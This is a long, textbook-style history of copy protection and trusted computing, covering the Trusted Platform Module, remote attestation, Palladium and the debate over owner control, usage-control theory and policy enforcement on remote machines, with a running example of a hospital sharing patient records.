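Biddle and colleagues argued that no such system could keep popular works off the darknet, their name for the networks where people share copies. They assumed that some users will always get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users to each other. If so, one person who extracts a film can supply everyone else, including people who could not have broken the protection themselves.

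They also distinguished systems by how far a break spreads. DVD encryption was vulnerable to what they called "break once, break everywhere", because the method that broke one disc or player worked on all of them. A stronger system would give each device its own secrets, so that opening one would not help an attacker open the next. Even then, an attacker who opened one device could release every work it could play. Stefik had conceded that anyone can film a screen or record a loudspeaker, though the copy would be worse than the original.

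The effect of protection then depends on how copies spread. Even sophisticated protection has little effect if copies reach everyone instantly, but weak protection works well if people share only within small, isolated groups. Lawsuits had shut down central music servers and then Napster, which left the files on users' computers but kept a central index of them. Biddle and colleagues expected sharing to continue among friends, whose overlapping groups would pass popular works along.

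Protection could also reduce sales, because a song that its buyer could not copy freely was less useful than the unauthorised version. Biddle and colleagues concluded that a seller would probably earn more without protection and should compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost.

### Revocation, licensing and convenience

Enforcing usage rules can be worthwhile even if it does not stop every copy. Biddle and colleagues observed that the rights-management systems of the time typically protected their content for months or years, though that content was of little interest and also available unprotected. They said DVDs had sold beyond the industry's wildest expectations despite DeCSS. In 2002, downloading a film still took determination, while renting one cost a few dollars.

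Licensing also kept the DVD players sold in shops to the rules, even when hobbyists' programs ignored them, because manufacturers needed keys and had to accept the studios' conditions to get them. Stefik had also planned for security breaches, with hotlists of rogue devices and an insurance premium on each transaction that rose with the risk. Low prices and convenience alone could explain the DVD's success, so it does not show how much the encryption contributed.

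### Business data with few recipients

The break-once argument applies to mass-market works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which usually have few recipients. They also thought that companies mostly try to obey the law and would police their own networks. A business that shares data knows who received it and can sue them. It can also mark each recipient's copy differently, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source.

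Stefik's notation can express most of the terms that the hospital set for its patient records:

```
Play    player: the approved program only
        uses: 1,000
        until: the deletion date
```

Usage rules have no equivalent of the limit to a single study, for the same reason that they have none of fair use. The hospital could require a certificate from the people working on that study, but they could then use the program's answers for another one. The date ends the right to use the records but does not itself erase them. Stefik left it to the storage policy of Bob's repository whether to erase his expired book. Later systems for sharing data between organisations also had to deal with limits on purpose and with end dates.

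With fewer recipients, there are also fewer people looking for a weakness, and the analysis company has a contract and a reputation to lose. But while a film studio can still sell a film after copies appear online, patients cannot make leaked records private again. Revoking the company's keys would protect only the records the hospital had not yet sent.

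## The Trusted Platform Module and the dispute over who controls the PC, 1999 to 2010

In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) to agree on a security chip for ordinary PCs. The alliance published its first specification in 2000, and IBM was selling ThinkPad laptops with such a chip by May 2002. In April 2003 a successor body, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), took over the specification. The chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), gave the PC a key that the user could not copy and a standard way to report which software had started, both of which it had lacked in 1997.

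A TPM does much less than Yee's coprocessor. It stores keys, computes signatures and keeps a few records, but it does not run the owner's programs. The chip only answers requests from the rest of the computer, as Safford (2002) stressed in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, so it cannot stop the PC from running anything.

### Measured boot

The chip keeps its records in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Restarting the computer sets them to zero. After that, software can change a register in only one way, called extending it:

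PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

Here m is a new measurement, || joins two strings, and H is a hash function (SHA-1 in the early chips). The register holds 160 bits, however many measurements have gone into it.

In measured boot, each stage of start-up hashes the next stage, extends a register with the hash, and only then runs it. A small piece of firmware that is meant to be unchangeable runs first and measures the rest of the BIOS. The BIOS measures the boot loader, which measures the operating system kernel. A malicious boot loader can record false hashes for everything that comes after it, but its own hash is already in the register by the time it runs.

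A toy hash function shows the effect. Let H(x, m) = (31x + m) mod 101, the remainder after dividing 31x + m by 101. Suppose the BIOS, boot loader and kernel have measurements 12, 7 and 40.

| Order of measurements | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 7, 40 | 12 | 76 | 73 |
| 7, 12, 40 | 7 | 27 | 69 |

The same three numbers in a different order give a different result, so the register records order as well as content.

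The toy function is not secure. If an attacker installs a boot loader with the measurement 99, the register holds 67 after the second step. The attacker can then extend it with 16, which brings it to 73, the value of a clean start. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly calculate such a correcting number, so malicious software can still extend the register but cannot restore a good value.

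### Quotes and sealing

A quote is a signed copy of the registers. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) uses quotes in the usual attestation exchange of nonce, signature and certificate check. The analysis company's server would send the hospital a quote and the full list of measurements, which the server keeps in ordinary memory. The hospital would then repeat the extensions on the list and compare the result with the signed value.

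The list itself needs no protection. In the toy example, a server that ran the bad boot loader and then the normal kernel has 97 in its register. If the company sends the clean list of 12, 7 and 40, the hospital calculates 73 and sees that the list is false.

Sailer and colleagues pointed out that two clean quotes, one before the hospital sends the records and one when it gets the answer, do not rule out bad software in between. The company could have run it and then restarted the machine, which wipes the register. The researchers' remedy uses counters in the TPM that can only go up. If the BIOS increases a counter at each start and the kernel adds the counter's value to the list, the hospital can detect a restart. The exchange is also open to relay attacks, in which an operator passes the request on to a different machine running clean software.

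Sealing uses the registers without any remote party. The chip encrypts data, typically a key, ties it to a register value, and decrypts it only if the register holds that value again. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, gives the example of a private diary on a PC. If a virus emails the sealed diary to a stranger, the stranger's computer cannot open it, and neither can a doctored copy of the diary software on the original PC. A legitimate update also changes the measurements, so the PC's user has to reseal the data or keep a recovery key.

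How far the hospital could rely on this depended on the attacker. Safford wrote that the designers meant to protect a user's data from outside attack, and that defending against the machine's own owner was a much harder problem. IBM's version sat on a small plug-in board with no special protection against tampering. Sailer and colleagues also excluded direct hardware attacks from their threat model. A quote could therefore expose a remote intruder or a careless administrator, but it was weaker evidence if the company was willing to open the server and attack the hardware.

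### A unique key and the user's privacy

Proving that a quote comes from a genuine chip requires a key that somebody has vouched for. Each TPM has an endorsement key, a unique key pair whose public half the manufacturer can record. If the chip signed every quote with that key, every website and shop that received one could recognise the same PC. Intel had recently angered the public with a readable serial number in its Pentium III processor.

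The first answer was to sign with other keys. A TPM can generate as many attestation identity keys as its user wants. It sends each new public key to a "privacy certification authority" and uses the endorsement key to show that the new key came from a real chip. The authority then certifies that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, without identifying which one. A user could have one identity for a bank and a different one for a shop.

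*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes two drawbacks of relying on the authority. The authority takes part in every transaction, so it must always be online, yet be as secure as certification authorities that normally work offline. It also knows which identity belongs to which chip, and could tell the bank and the shop. In practice, few people could use even this system. Safford reported that IBM had never recorded any endorsement keys, because no customer had asked it to. IBM's early chips could seal data but could not prove to a stranger that they were genuine.

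In 2004, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which removed the need for an authority in each transaction and was adopted in version 1.2 of the TPM specification. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, certifies a secret number inside the chip once, without learning the number. The chip can then prove to anyone that it holds a certified secret, without revealing the certificate or the secret.

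The proof builds on a method for showing that one knows a number without revealing it. Suppose the secret is f = 5 and a website uses the base 2. All results are remainders after division by 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The chip's pseudonym N at this site is 9, the remainder when 2⁵ = 32 is divided by 23.

1. The chip picks a random number r = 6 and sends t = 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18.
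2. The site replies with a random challenge, c = 4.
3. The chip returns s = r − cf = 6 − 20 = −14, which is 8 when counted in steps of 11.
4. The site checks that 2ˢ × Nᶜ equals t. Here 2⁸ leaves 3 and 9⁴ leaves 6, and 3 × 6 = 18.

The random r hides f. But anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same t could calculate f from the two answers, so the site can conclude that the chip knows f. The numbers in this example are small enough that the site could find f by trying every value, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. In full DAA, the chip also proves that the issuer certified the same f.

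At a second site, with the base 3, the same chip has the pseudonym 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 13. With numbers of realistic size, the two sites could not tell that their pseudonyms belong to one PC. If somebody extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, each site can compute the matching pseudonym and block it. A site can also treat a pseudonym as suspect if it turns up too often. This check works only while the site keeps the same base, and during that time the site can link a user's visits. Camenisch leaves how long to keep a base to each site's risk policy. Because the chip is slow, the PC's main processor does as much of the work as possible. Malicious software on the PC can therefore destroy the user's anonymity by adding an identifier to each message, but it cannot pass as a genuine TPM without the chip's help.

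*Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited* (Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, 2016) reports that manufacturers had built Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) into millions of chips and that Intel used a variant in its SGX enclaves. The scheme's security took longer to establish. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen found and repaired a privacy weakness in the original scheme that an eavesdropper could exploit. Camenisch and colleagues found errors in the security proofs of several later versions.

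### Measuring a running Linux system

The TCG's measurements stopped at the boot loader. From an approved boot loader, the hospital can learn little about the program that will read its records. Sailer and colleagues at IBM extended the chain of measurements to applications with their Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) for Linux.

Their modified kernel hashed each program and shared library before running it, and each kernel module it loaded. They also changed the command shell, bash, to request a hash of each script and configuration file before reading it. Other interpreters, such as Perl, would need a similar change. The kernel added each new hash to a list and extended a TPM register with it. If anyone tried to get around the measurements, for instance by writing directly to the kernel's memory, the kernel extended the register with a random number and then deleted the number, so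 the list could not match the register until the next restart.

The log of everything a system ran stayed short. A typical web server produced about 250 entries, and a desktop with a graphical interface had 500 to 600 after a week, including 60 to 100 for bash files. By contrast, Terra, a research system that measured a virtual machine's disk block by block, needed about 20 megabytes of hashes for a 4-gigabyte disk.

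IMA also added little delay, because the kernel tracked which files it had already hashed, and rehashed a file only if it might have changed. Loading a file into memory took 1.65 microseconds without IMA and 1.73 with it if the file was unchanged, as it was in more than 99.9% of cases. A new file took about 5,430 microseconds, nearly all of it to extend the register in the slow TPM and add the list entry. Hashing ran at about 80 megabytes a second, so a 1-megabyte file took another 12.7 milliseconds.

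To test detection, Sailer and colleagues attacked their own machine with lrk5, a rootkit, or set of tools for hiding an intrusion. It replaced syslogd, the program that writes the system log, with a doctored version. The original program was entry 110 on the list, and the doctored one appeared as entry 525 with a different hash. IMA did not stop the attack, but anyone who asked for a quote afterwards could see it.

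The rootkit was a favourable test because it put a changed file on the disk. An attacker who exploits a bug in a running program changes its memory but not its file, so the hash stays the same. Sailer and colleagues treated a program's hash as sufficient to describe its behaviour, and left the remote party to decide whether the program could cope with hostile input. They also saw no use in measuring changing data, such as a database of orders, because no remote party could know the correct hash.

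The other limit is the remote party's list of good hashes. An unknown hash can come from a security update, an unfamiliar program or an attack, and the hash does not show which. Usually a single untrusted entry makes the whole machine untrusted. The hospital would therefore need a current list of every acceptable version of several hundred files, removing old versions as people find flaws in them. Sailer and colleagues suggested that trusted third parties could sign good hashes, but someone would still have to do the same work. Programs also load in an unpredictable order, so two healthy machines with the same files can end up with different register values, which makes sealing to such a register impractical. Later researchers tried to attest to a program's properties instead of its hash.

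The list also shows the remote party exactly what is on the machine. A hospital can use it to find a rootkit, and a software company could use it to find a competitor's product.

### Palladium

Microsoft planned to build a much larger system around such a chip. Peter Biddle, who co-wrote the darknet paper, began the work in 1997 to protect films and music on PCs. *Newsweek* made the project public in June 2002 under its codename, Palladium. In January 2003 Microsoft renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB).

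The design put a second, small operating system kernel, called the nexus, next to Windows on the same PC. Microsoft (2003) listed four features for programs that ran on the nexus. The hardware would hide their memory from all other software, including Windows. The programs could seal data and attest to remote parties what they were. Encrypted paths from the keyboard and to the screen would keep spyware from reading what the user typed or saw. The design required new processors, chipsets, graphics hardware and a new version of the TPM. Ordinary programs, and viruses, would still run under Windows as before.

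A data owner would then not have to assess all of Windows, because the trusted computing base would shrink to the hardware, the nexus and one program. This design applies the reference monitor idea to a PC.

### The case against

Ross Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, argued that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. (He was a computer scientist at Cambridge, not the James Anderson who described the reference monitor.) He thought the main danger was lock-in. If a law firm had received sealed documents from a thousand clients and wanted to move from Microsoft Office to a rival, it would need a signed permission from each client to convert them, whereas it could convert ordinary files without asking. He expected that Microsoft could then raise its prices, because the value of a software company roughly equals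 what it would cost its customers to leave.

He also warned of censorship. If programs follow their publisher's rules and nobody can alter them, a court or government could order the publisher to delete a document everywhere. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, similarly argued in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002) that media and computer companies were planning to make computers obey them instead of their users. In the GNU Project's version of the essay, he adds that accepting a program's terms once does not protect users, because the publisher can change the terms after users have come to depend on the program.

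Users could switch the chip off, but Ross Anderson thought that option would mean little if banks and popular programs required the chip. He predicted that by 2008 the drawbacks of switching it off might be intolerable.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected specifically to remote attestation. He accepted that hidden memory, secure input and sealing were useful, and he rejected the common claim that the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved software. At the time, a website could demand Microsoft's browser, but any other browser could claim to be that one. When MSN, Microsoft's own site, briefly refused other browsers, their users got in this way. Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows machines, worked because a Windows computer could not tell it from a Microsoft server. With attestation, neither method would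 work, because a company would have proof of what its customers were running and could refuse to deal with those who ran anything other than the software it required.

### The case for

Ross Anderson first published his FAQ in June 2002, and Safford answered an earlier version of it. He said it confused the TPM, Palladium and rights management with one another. The FAQ described a chip that took charge of start-up, checked lists of approved hardware and blocked pirated programs. The specification included none of these functions, and Safford had checked his statements on a working machine. He called rights management stupid, but said that blaming the TPM for it was like blaming encryption for terrorists' messages.

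Safford was largely right on these technical points, and the 2003 version of the FAQ describes the chip as a passive component that stores a hash. Ross Anderson had predicted that the TPM would move into the main processor, where it would be harder to attack. Safford dismissed this as speculation, but processor manufacturers later built TPMs into their chips.

Microsoft replied that users would decide which nexus and which protected programs could run, and that anyone could write them without its approval. It said it would publish the source code of the trusted part for review. It also said NGSCB was not designed to resist hardware attacks by the person in control of the PC. This made NGSCB look less like a tool to be used against that person, although most PC buyers cannot attack the hardware.

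Martín Abadi, a co-author of the 1992 "speaks for" theory, argued that the secure kernel could act as a local trusted third party for both sides. Two parties who distrust each other often rely on a neutral one, such as a notary, to hold a secret or check a claim. A kernel that neither can alter could do this inside one party's computer. The hospital and the company could agree on a program, and the kernel would keep the records from the company's administrators and stop the program from reading the company's other files. On this view, attestation lets people deal with each other when they would otherwise refuse. The argument holds only if both sides have a real choice of program, and the critics' examples were mostly of large companies setting terms for individuals.

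### Owner Override

Schoen proposed a change that he thought would keep the benefits. The idea was public by October 2002, when Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* described it. Under the proposal, which Schoen specified in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a PC's owner who was physically present could make the TPM sign register values of the owner's choice instead of the real ones. Malware could not do this, because it could not prove physical presence. A remote party would therefore learn of software changes made without the owner's knowledge, but not of changes the owner made on purpose.

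| | Can a remote party detect a virus? | Can it enforce rules against the PC's owner? |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | No | No |
| Attestation | Yes | Yes |
| Attestation with Owner Override | Yes | No |

By "owner" Schoen meant the person who owns the PC, whom a film studio or a hospital would regard as the operator. He admitted that his change would rule out any scheme that sends data to an adversary's computer and controls what the adversary does with it. His examples were distributed computing on strangers' machines and preventing cheating in online games. The hospital's case is of the same kind, because the company owns the server and could attest to the approved program while running another one. Companies could still check their employees' PCs, because they own them.

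The disagreement was thus about whether a PC should be able to stop its owner from breaking a promise. Schoen had a strong case against this for home users dealing with Microsoft. But between two organisations of similar power, being able to make a binding promise helps the one that makes it, since the hospital would not share its records without one.

Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed the override as a way to remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Stanford CIS (2003) compared it with a legal ban on misusing attestation to shut out competitors, and could not decide between the two. A ban would not affect the hospital's use of attestation, but a company can easily present an anti-competitive rule as a security measure. The TCG's members resisted the override. EFF (2004) noted that the group's own design principles acknowledged a shift in the balance of power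 and a risk to competition, but complained that existing TPMs could still readily be abused.

### What shipped, and where the dispute went

Microsoft never released NGSCB as designed. Software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for the nexus, and in 2004 Microsoft announced a revision that would not require them to. According to reports in 2005, it was cutting the plan back to meet its 2006 deadline for Windows Vista. The remaining part was BitLocker, which encrypts a disk and can use the TPM to release the key only if the boot files are unchanged. This is sealing, the feature Schoen had welcomed, and it does not involve remote attestation. Ross Anderson's forecast for 2008 therefore failed, but partly because the product it was about did not ship, so its failure is weak evidence about how attestation would have affected competition.

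TPMs spread anyway, and Windows 11 requires one. Disputes over control now extend to the recovery keys for disk encryption. In January 2026 the GNU Project complained in *Proprietary Insecurity* that Windows sends these keys to Microsoft, which cannot refuse to give them to the FBI.

The argument over who controls the machine moved to phones. Cory Doctorow, a writer who had long campaigned with the EFF, distinguished two uses of a TPM in Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012). In "lockdown", the chip comes with the manufacturer's list of trusted keys, and the device starts only software signed with them. In "certainty", the user chooses the keys and can use the chip to check that the intended software started. He wrote that the technology already locked down phones, tablets and consoles. Lockdown is secure boot with somebody else's keys, but phones also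 gained remote attestation. An Android app can ask Google's Play Integrity service whether it is running on a device that Google has certified, and a bank's app can refuse to work if it is not. A phone with a different operating system may fail the check even if that system is more secure.

In 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar scheme for browsers, Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request a signed token attesting to the visitor's device and software. Its stated aims included detecting bots and fake traffic. Critics objected that sites would use the token to block unapproved browsers and operating systems, the first abuse on Schoen's list twenty years earlier. Google dropped the proposal that November.

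## From identifying code to enforcing policies, 2002 to 2012

A TPM quote and its list of measurements could show the hospital which programs the company's server had loaded. But the hospital's four terms are mostly about what a program does with the records once it is running. A program with an approved hash may still have a bug, or may read its query limit from a file that the company can edit. In the 2000s, researchers tried to establish which rules a machine can enforce at all, and looked for ways to give a remote party evidence of a program's behaviour.

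### What a hash leaves out

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) traced the problem to the fact that a machine proves only which binary it is running, while the remote party wants to know whether the software will follow a policy. The remote party relies on the vendor for everything else. The signatures tie the vendor's claim to the program but don't show that the claim is true.

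A hash also doesn't show the program's later state or its input, and the remote party has to recognize the exact files. If a program has 20 independent patches that users can install in any combination, there are 2²⁰ possible versions, just over a million, each with its own hash. Haldar and colleagues expected lists of approved software to lag behind, and some users to put off security patches so that their machines would still pass the check. Hashes suit cash machines because one company controls every version of the software.

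### The usage control model

Park and Sandhu's model of 2004 gives a vocabulary for rules about behaviour. In it, a decision to allow use depends on three kinds of factor:

- Authorizations test attributes of the user and the data, such as the user's job or remaining credit.
- Obligations are acts the user must perform before or during use, such as accepting a licence or keeping an advertisement open.
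- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the load on the system.

The machine can check each factor before or throughout use, and can update an attribute before, during or after use. Park and Sandhu worked out 16 basic combinations.

The order of a program's steps matters when the operator is an adversary. Suppose the program answers a query and then lowers the count of remaining queries. The operator can cut the power between the two steps and get the answer without using up a query. If the program lowers the count first, the operator loses a query by cutting the power.

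Agreiter, Alam and colleagues (2007), in *A Technical Architecture for Enforcing Usage Control Requirements in Service-Oriented Architectures*, divided the rules differently, into usage restrictions, which forbid something ("access data at most once"), and action requirements, which demand something ("notify owner whenever the data is accessed"). A machine can obey a restriction by refusing a request, but it has to act to meet an action requirement, and this difference determines much of what an owner can enforce on somebody else's computer.

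### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of any mechanism that watches a running program and stops it when its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different input. A policy therefore has to meet three requirements before a monitor can enforce it:

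1. The policy judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.
3. Every violation happens at some definite step.

Let P(σ) mean that the run σ obeys the policy, and let τσ be a run that starts with τ and continues with σ. The second and third requirements are then

¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ,

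¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(τ) for some finite beginning τ of σ.

Policies that meet all three requirements are safety properties, which roughly means that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* present this theorem as a law about Anderson's reference monitor.

The rule "send nothing over the network after reading a record" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it with two states. The monitor starts in a state where it allows everything, switches to the other when the program first reads a record, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send anything.

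"Delete the records eventually" is not a safety property, because at any step the deletion could still happen later. "The answers reveal nothing about any one patient" is not one either, because checking it requires comparing an answer with the one the program would have given if the patient's record had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that took place.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, because monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. "Delete the records by 1 June" is a safety property, since a violation happens at a definite moment. But stopping the program leaves the records on the disk, and no monitor can stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, dealt with such cases by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. Pretschner, Hilty and Basin had similarly divided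 whole rules into controllable and observable ones in 2006.

Other theorists gave the monitor more powers, such as inserting actions. That monitor could run the delete command on 31 May, but the company can switch its server off on 30 May and keep the disk. Switching the server off does not help the company get a 1,001st answer, because a monitor that isn't running answers nothing. An owner can therefore enforce a rule more easily if the machine obeys it by doing nothing.

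### The hospital's four terms

| Term | In the usage control model | Safety property? | Can a mechanism prevent violations? | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the approved program reads the records | Authorization, before and during use | Yes | Yes, if only that program can get the key | Measurement and key release |
| One study only | Authorization based on a stated purpose | No, because the purpose is not among the events a monitor sees | Only in part | A check on outputs and a legal remedy |
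| At most 1,000 queries | Authorization, with an attribute that each query changes | Yes | Yes | A counter the company cannot reset |
| Deletion by a set date | Condition on the date, plus an act after use | Yes, but stopping the program is not enough | It can prevent later use, but cannot guarantee that no copy survives | A trusted clock, erasure of the key and a legal remedy |

Key release takes care of the rule about the approved program. The other three terms then depend on what that program does.

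To enforce the query limit, the program has to compare the number in its sealed file with a hardware counter that only goes up. Otherwise the company could reset the count by restoring an old copy of the file, which the TPM would unseal because the machine is in the same state as before. If the company runs the program on two servers, each with its own allowance of 1,000 queries, it gets 2,000 answers, so the hospital has to divide the allowance or keep a single count for both.

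The date involves two rules, one against later use and one requiring deletion. A monitor can enforce the first by refusing queries after the date, provided that the company cannot set the clock. The program could send the hospital a nonce before each query and refuse to answer without a signed reply giving the current time. Deletion requires an act rather than a refusal, but the hospital can make it matter less by ensuring that the company only ever holds encrypted copies. Those copies become useless once the program erases the only key on the server. Neither measure covers data the program has released in readable form, so the hospital needs its contract for that. Park and Sandhu's model has no obvious place for the deletion, because it defines obligations as acts before or during use.

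The limit to one study is the hardest term to enforce, because a monitor can't distinguish a query made for the agreed study from the same query made for a marketing campaign. The hospital can limit how the answers can be used by approving a program that calculates only the statistics in the study plan and never reports on fewer than, say, 20 patients. Even then, the company could ask how many patients have HIV and get the answer 41, then ask how many have HIV apart from the man admitted on 3 May and get 40. Each answer covers at least 20 patients, but together they reveal that the man has HIV. A program that keeps a record of earlier queries can refuse the second one, but someone has to foresee each such combination.

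Audits and courts must deal with what the company does with the answers outside the server. How well that works depends on the company's interests. Agreiter and colleagues pointed out that an outsourcing firm usually wants to obey its customer's rules, because breaking them would lose it a contract worth perhaps hundreds of thousands of euros. A web service that negotiates health insurance may have a strong interest in keeping the data.

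### Evidence about behaviour

Haldar and colleagues proposed using a virtual machine such as Java's to attest to the properties of programs. This kind of virtual machine runs portable code, unlike a hypervisor's, which imitates a whole computer. It can analyse a program before running it and monitor everything the program does afterwards. In semantic remote attestation, the remote party asks the virtual machine to check or enforce a property, or sends its own code to do the checking, and the virtual machine signs the result. Ordinary hashes are still needed to identify the virtual machine and its standard libraries, since the operator could otherwise replace a library's security class with a weaker one.

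The researchers tried this on a file-sharing protocol modelled on Gnutella, whose members accepted each other's announcements without checking them. An attacker could flood a victim with traffic by announcing that the victim had popular files. In the prototype, a server sent each member a small program that checked that outgoing messages gave the member's own network address and offered only files that existed. Sending 5,000 messages and replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. Network delay accounted for most of that time, so the test gives little idea of how much time more demanding checks would add.

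The other prototype came from a project that searches for very large prime numbers on volunteers' computers. The server had the virtual machine test each computer's speed and arithmetic precision, and used the results to assign work. Neither prototype used a security chip, because the researchers did not have one.

With semantic attestation, any program that has the required property can pass. This partly answers the objection by Schoen and others that attestation would let companies insist on particular products. A server can also place less trust in a client that passes only some checks, instead of refusing it. But the whole virtual machine and its libraries join the trusted computing base. Haldar and colleagues also found few existing analyses that checked what a remote party would want to know, since most were designed to protect a computer from downloaded code. They suggested information-flow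 analysis, which could show that a program does not leak confidential data. Such an analysis can cover rules that Schneider's monitor cannot, because it examines all possible runs of the code at once.

Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-Based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), proposed that a trusted third party judge software. A testing laboratory, for example, examines a configuration and certifies that it has some property, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory. The machine then proves that it has the property without having to reveal which product it runs. After an update, the laboratory certifies the new version, and the remote party's policy stays the same. Sandhu and Zhang, in *Peer-to-Peer Access Control Architecture Using Trusted Computing Technology* (2005), relied on similar certificates for machines outside a single company. These could certify, for example,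 that an application never stores a document unencrypted or never opens a network connection. Someone still has to examine every version and withdraw certificates when flaws are found.

Logical attestation comes from Nexus, an operating system that Sirer, Schneider and colleagues at Cornell University described in 2011. Its statements have the form "A says s", as in the "speaks for" logic of 1992, but here s can be a claim about a program. Suppose the hospital trusts a certain analysis tool to judge whether programs can reach the network. The reasoning would run:

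1. Hospital says (Tool ⇒ Hospital, on network access).
2. Tool says (program P cannot reach the network).
3. Therefore Hospital says (program P cannot reach the network).

If the hospital's policy releases the key to any program for which line 3 holds, the company presents lines 1 and 2 as a proof, and a component called a guard checks it. Line 2 could rest on an analysis of the program's code, on the program's hash, or on a mechanism that confines the program to make line 2 true. The hospital can see from the proof whom it is relying on.

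| Method | What the evidence states | Who vouches for the property |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attestation | Which binary started | Nobody directly, so the owner relies on its own review or the vendor |
| Semantic | The result of a check on the program | The virtual machine |
| Property-based | That the configuration has a certified property | The third party that examined it |
| Logical | Claims about the program, each with its source | Whichever sources the owner's policy accepts |

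Each of the newer methods still needs ordinary hashes at the bottom, to identify the virtual machine, the certified configuration or the operating system.

### A monitor on the recipient's machine

Sandhu and Zhang designed a reference monitor that would run on the recipient's PC and act for the data's owner. One of their examples is close to the hospital's problem: a doctor sends a patient's records to a consultant, who may read them for a limited time and may not pass them on. If Alice sends a document to Bob, the exchange runs as follows:

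1. Bob's monitor asks for the document and sends a signed hash of his viewing program.
2. Alice's monitor checks that hash and challenges Bob's monitor to identify itself.
3. Bob's monitor returns its own hash and public key, signed with a key from his TPM.
4. If Alice's monitor accepts them, it creates a key for the document, encrypts the key and the policy so that only Bob's monitor can read them, and sends both. Bob's monitor seals them.

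A sample policy lets Bob view a document ten times on his office PC with one version of one program. Each time he opens the document, his monitor checks the viewing program again, then decrypts the document, encrypts it under a new key for that program, and updates the number of views left.

If Bob may also use his laptop, the two machines have to share the count. He could transfer the policy each time he changes machines, which Sandhu and Zhang call inconvenient, or both machines could use a central service. Alice faces a similar problem if she withdraws permission, because Bob's machine may be offline and not receive the change for some time. The design assumes that every machine has suitable hardware and that nobody attacks it physically.

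*Security Enforcement Model for Distributed Usage Control* (Zhang, Seifert and Sandhu, 2008) described a working prototype for medical records. The prototype used a TPM and SELinux, a part of Linux that enforces rules even against a machine's administrators. The rule for the medical application contained two switches, one for the application's integrity and one for the computer's location. Background programs updated the switches. To implement the usage control model's ongoing check, SELinux checked the switches at every read or write, so it could cut off access to a file that was already open.

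Measuring a record file and storing the result in the TPM took 5,765 microseconds. After that, opening a protected file took 95 microseconds on average, compared with 88 without the integrity check. The delay was small, but enforcement had gaps. SELinux could not withdraw data that a program had already mapped into its memory, and the integrity program checked for changes only at intervals. The location came from sources such as the network address or a nearby Wi-Fi station, which a determined operator can fake.

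The design by Agreiter and colleagues also covers required actions, such as deleting a document after 48 hours. A component called the gateway wakes the enforcement software at regular intervals to carry them out. The owner has to trust each application as a whole. Once the owner accepts a viewer, it has full access to the document, and the owner relies on it not to misuse that access.

### Trusted Virtual Domains

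IBM researchers wanted to apply one policy to a group of machines. Their position paper, *Trusted Virtual Domains* (Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues, 2005), describes a hypothetical drug company that wants to measure the death rate among patients on an experimental mix of medicines but lacks the computing power. Both the query and the patients' data are secret. Any outside computer that offers to do the work would have to show that it isolates the task from other users, encrypts whatever it writes to disk and wipes everything at the end.

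A trusted virtual domain is a set of virtual machines, possibly on computers that belong to different organisations, with a protected channel between them. Bussani, Griffin and colleagues (2005), in a white paper also called *Trusted Virtual Domains*, describe a design in which a virtual machine has to show that it meets the domain's policy before it joins. Members can then communicate freely with each other, while the policy limits traffic to outsiders. A controller keeps track of the software on each member and can quarantine one that runs something unapproved. The policy can include statements such as "confidential information must never leave the domain", but only if other members can verify them remotely.

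In one case study, a shop chain outsources its payroll. The payroll company sets up a domain that spans both companies' computers, and the chain's head of IT can check that the chain's data stay separate from other customers' data. The white paper has no measurements, and this case study and another about managing customers' PCs describe proposed uses.

### Shamon

Shamon, short for "shared reference monitor", put part of this plan into practice. *DeuTeRiuM* (McCune, Berger and colleagues, 2006) described the system under an earlier name, and *Shamon* (McCune, Berger and colleagues, 2006) followed in December. The system gives each virtual machine a label, such as "green", and lets virtual machines with the same label communicate even if they run on different computers. The reference monitors on the separate computers act together as one.

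On each computer, the Xen hypervisor controls what the virtual machines can share. A trusted virtual machine running Linux controls the network. It sends traffic between computers through encrypted tunnels that are also labeled, so a green virtual machine can use only green tunnels. When a computer joins, the two sides agree on what the labels mean, and each attests its hypervisor, trusted virtual machine and policies to the other before the tunnel opens. The hypervisor layer also supports a rule that prevents certain workloads, such as those of two rival banks, from running on one computer at the same time.

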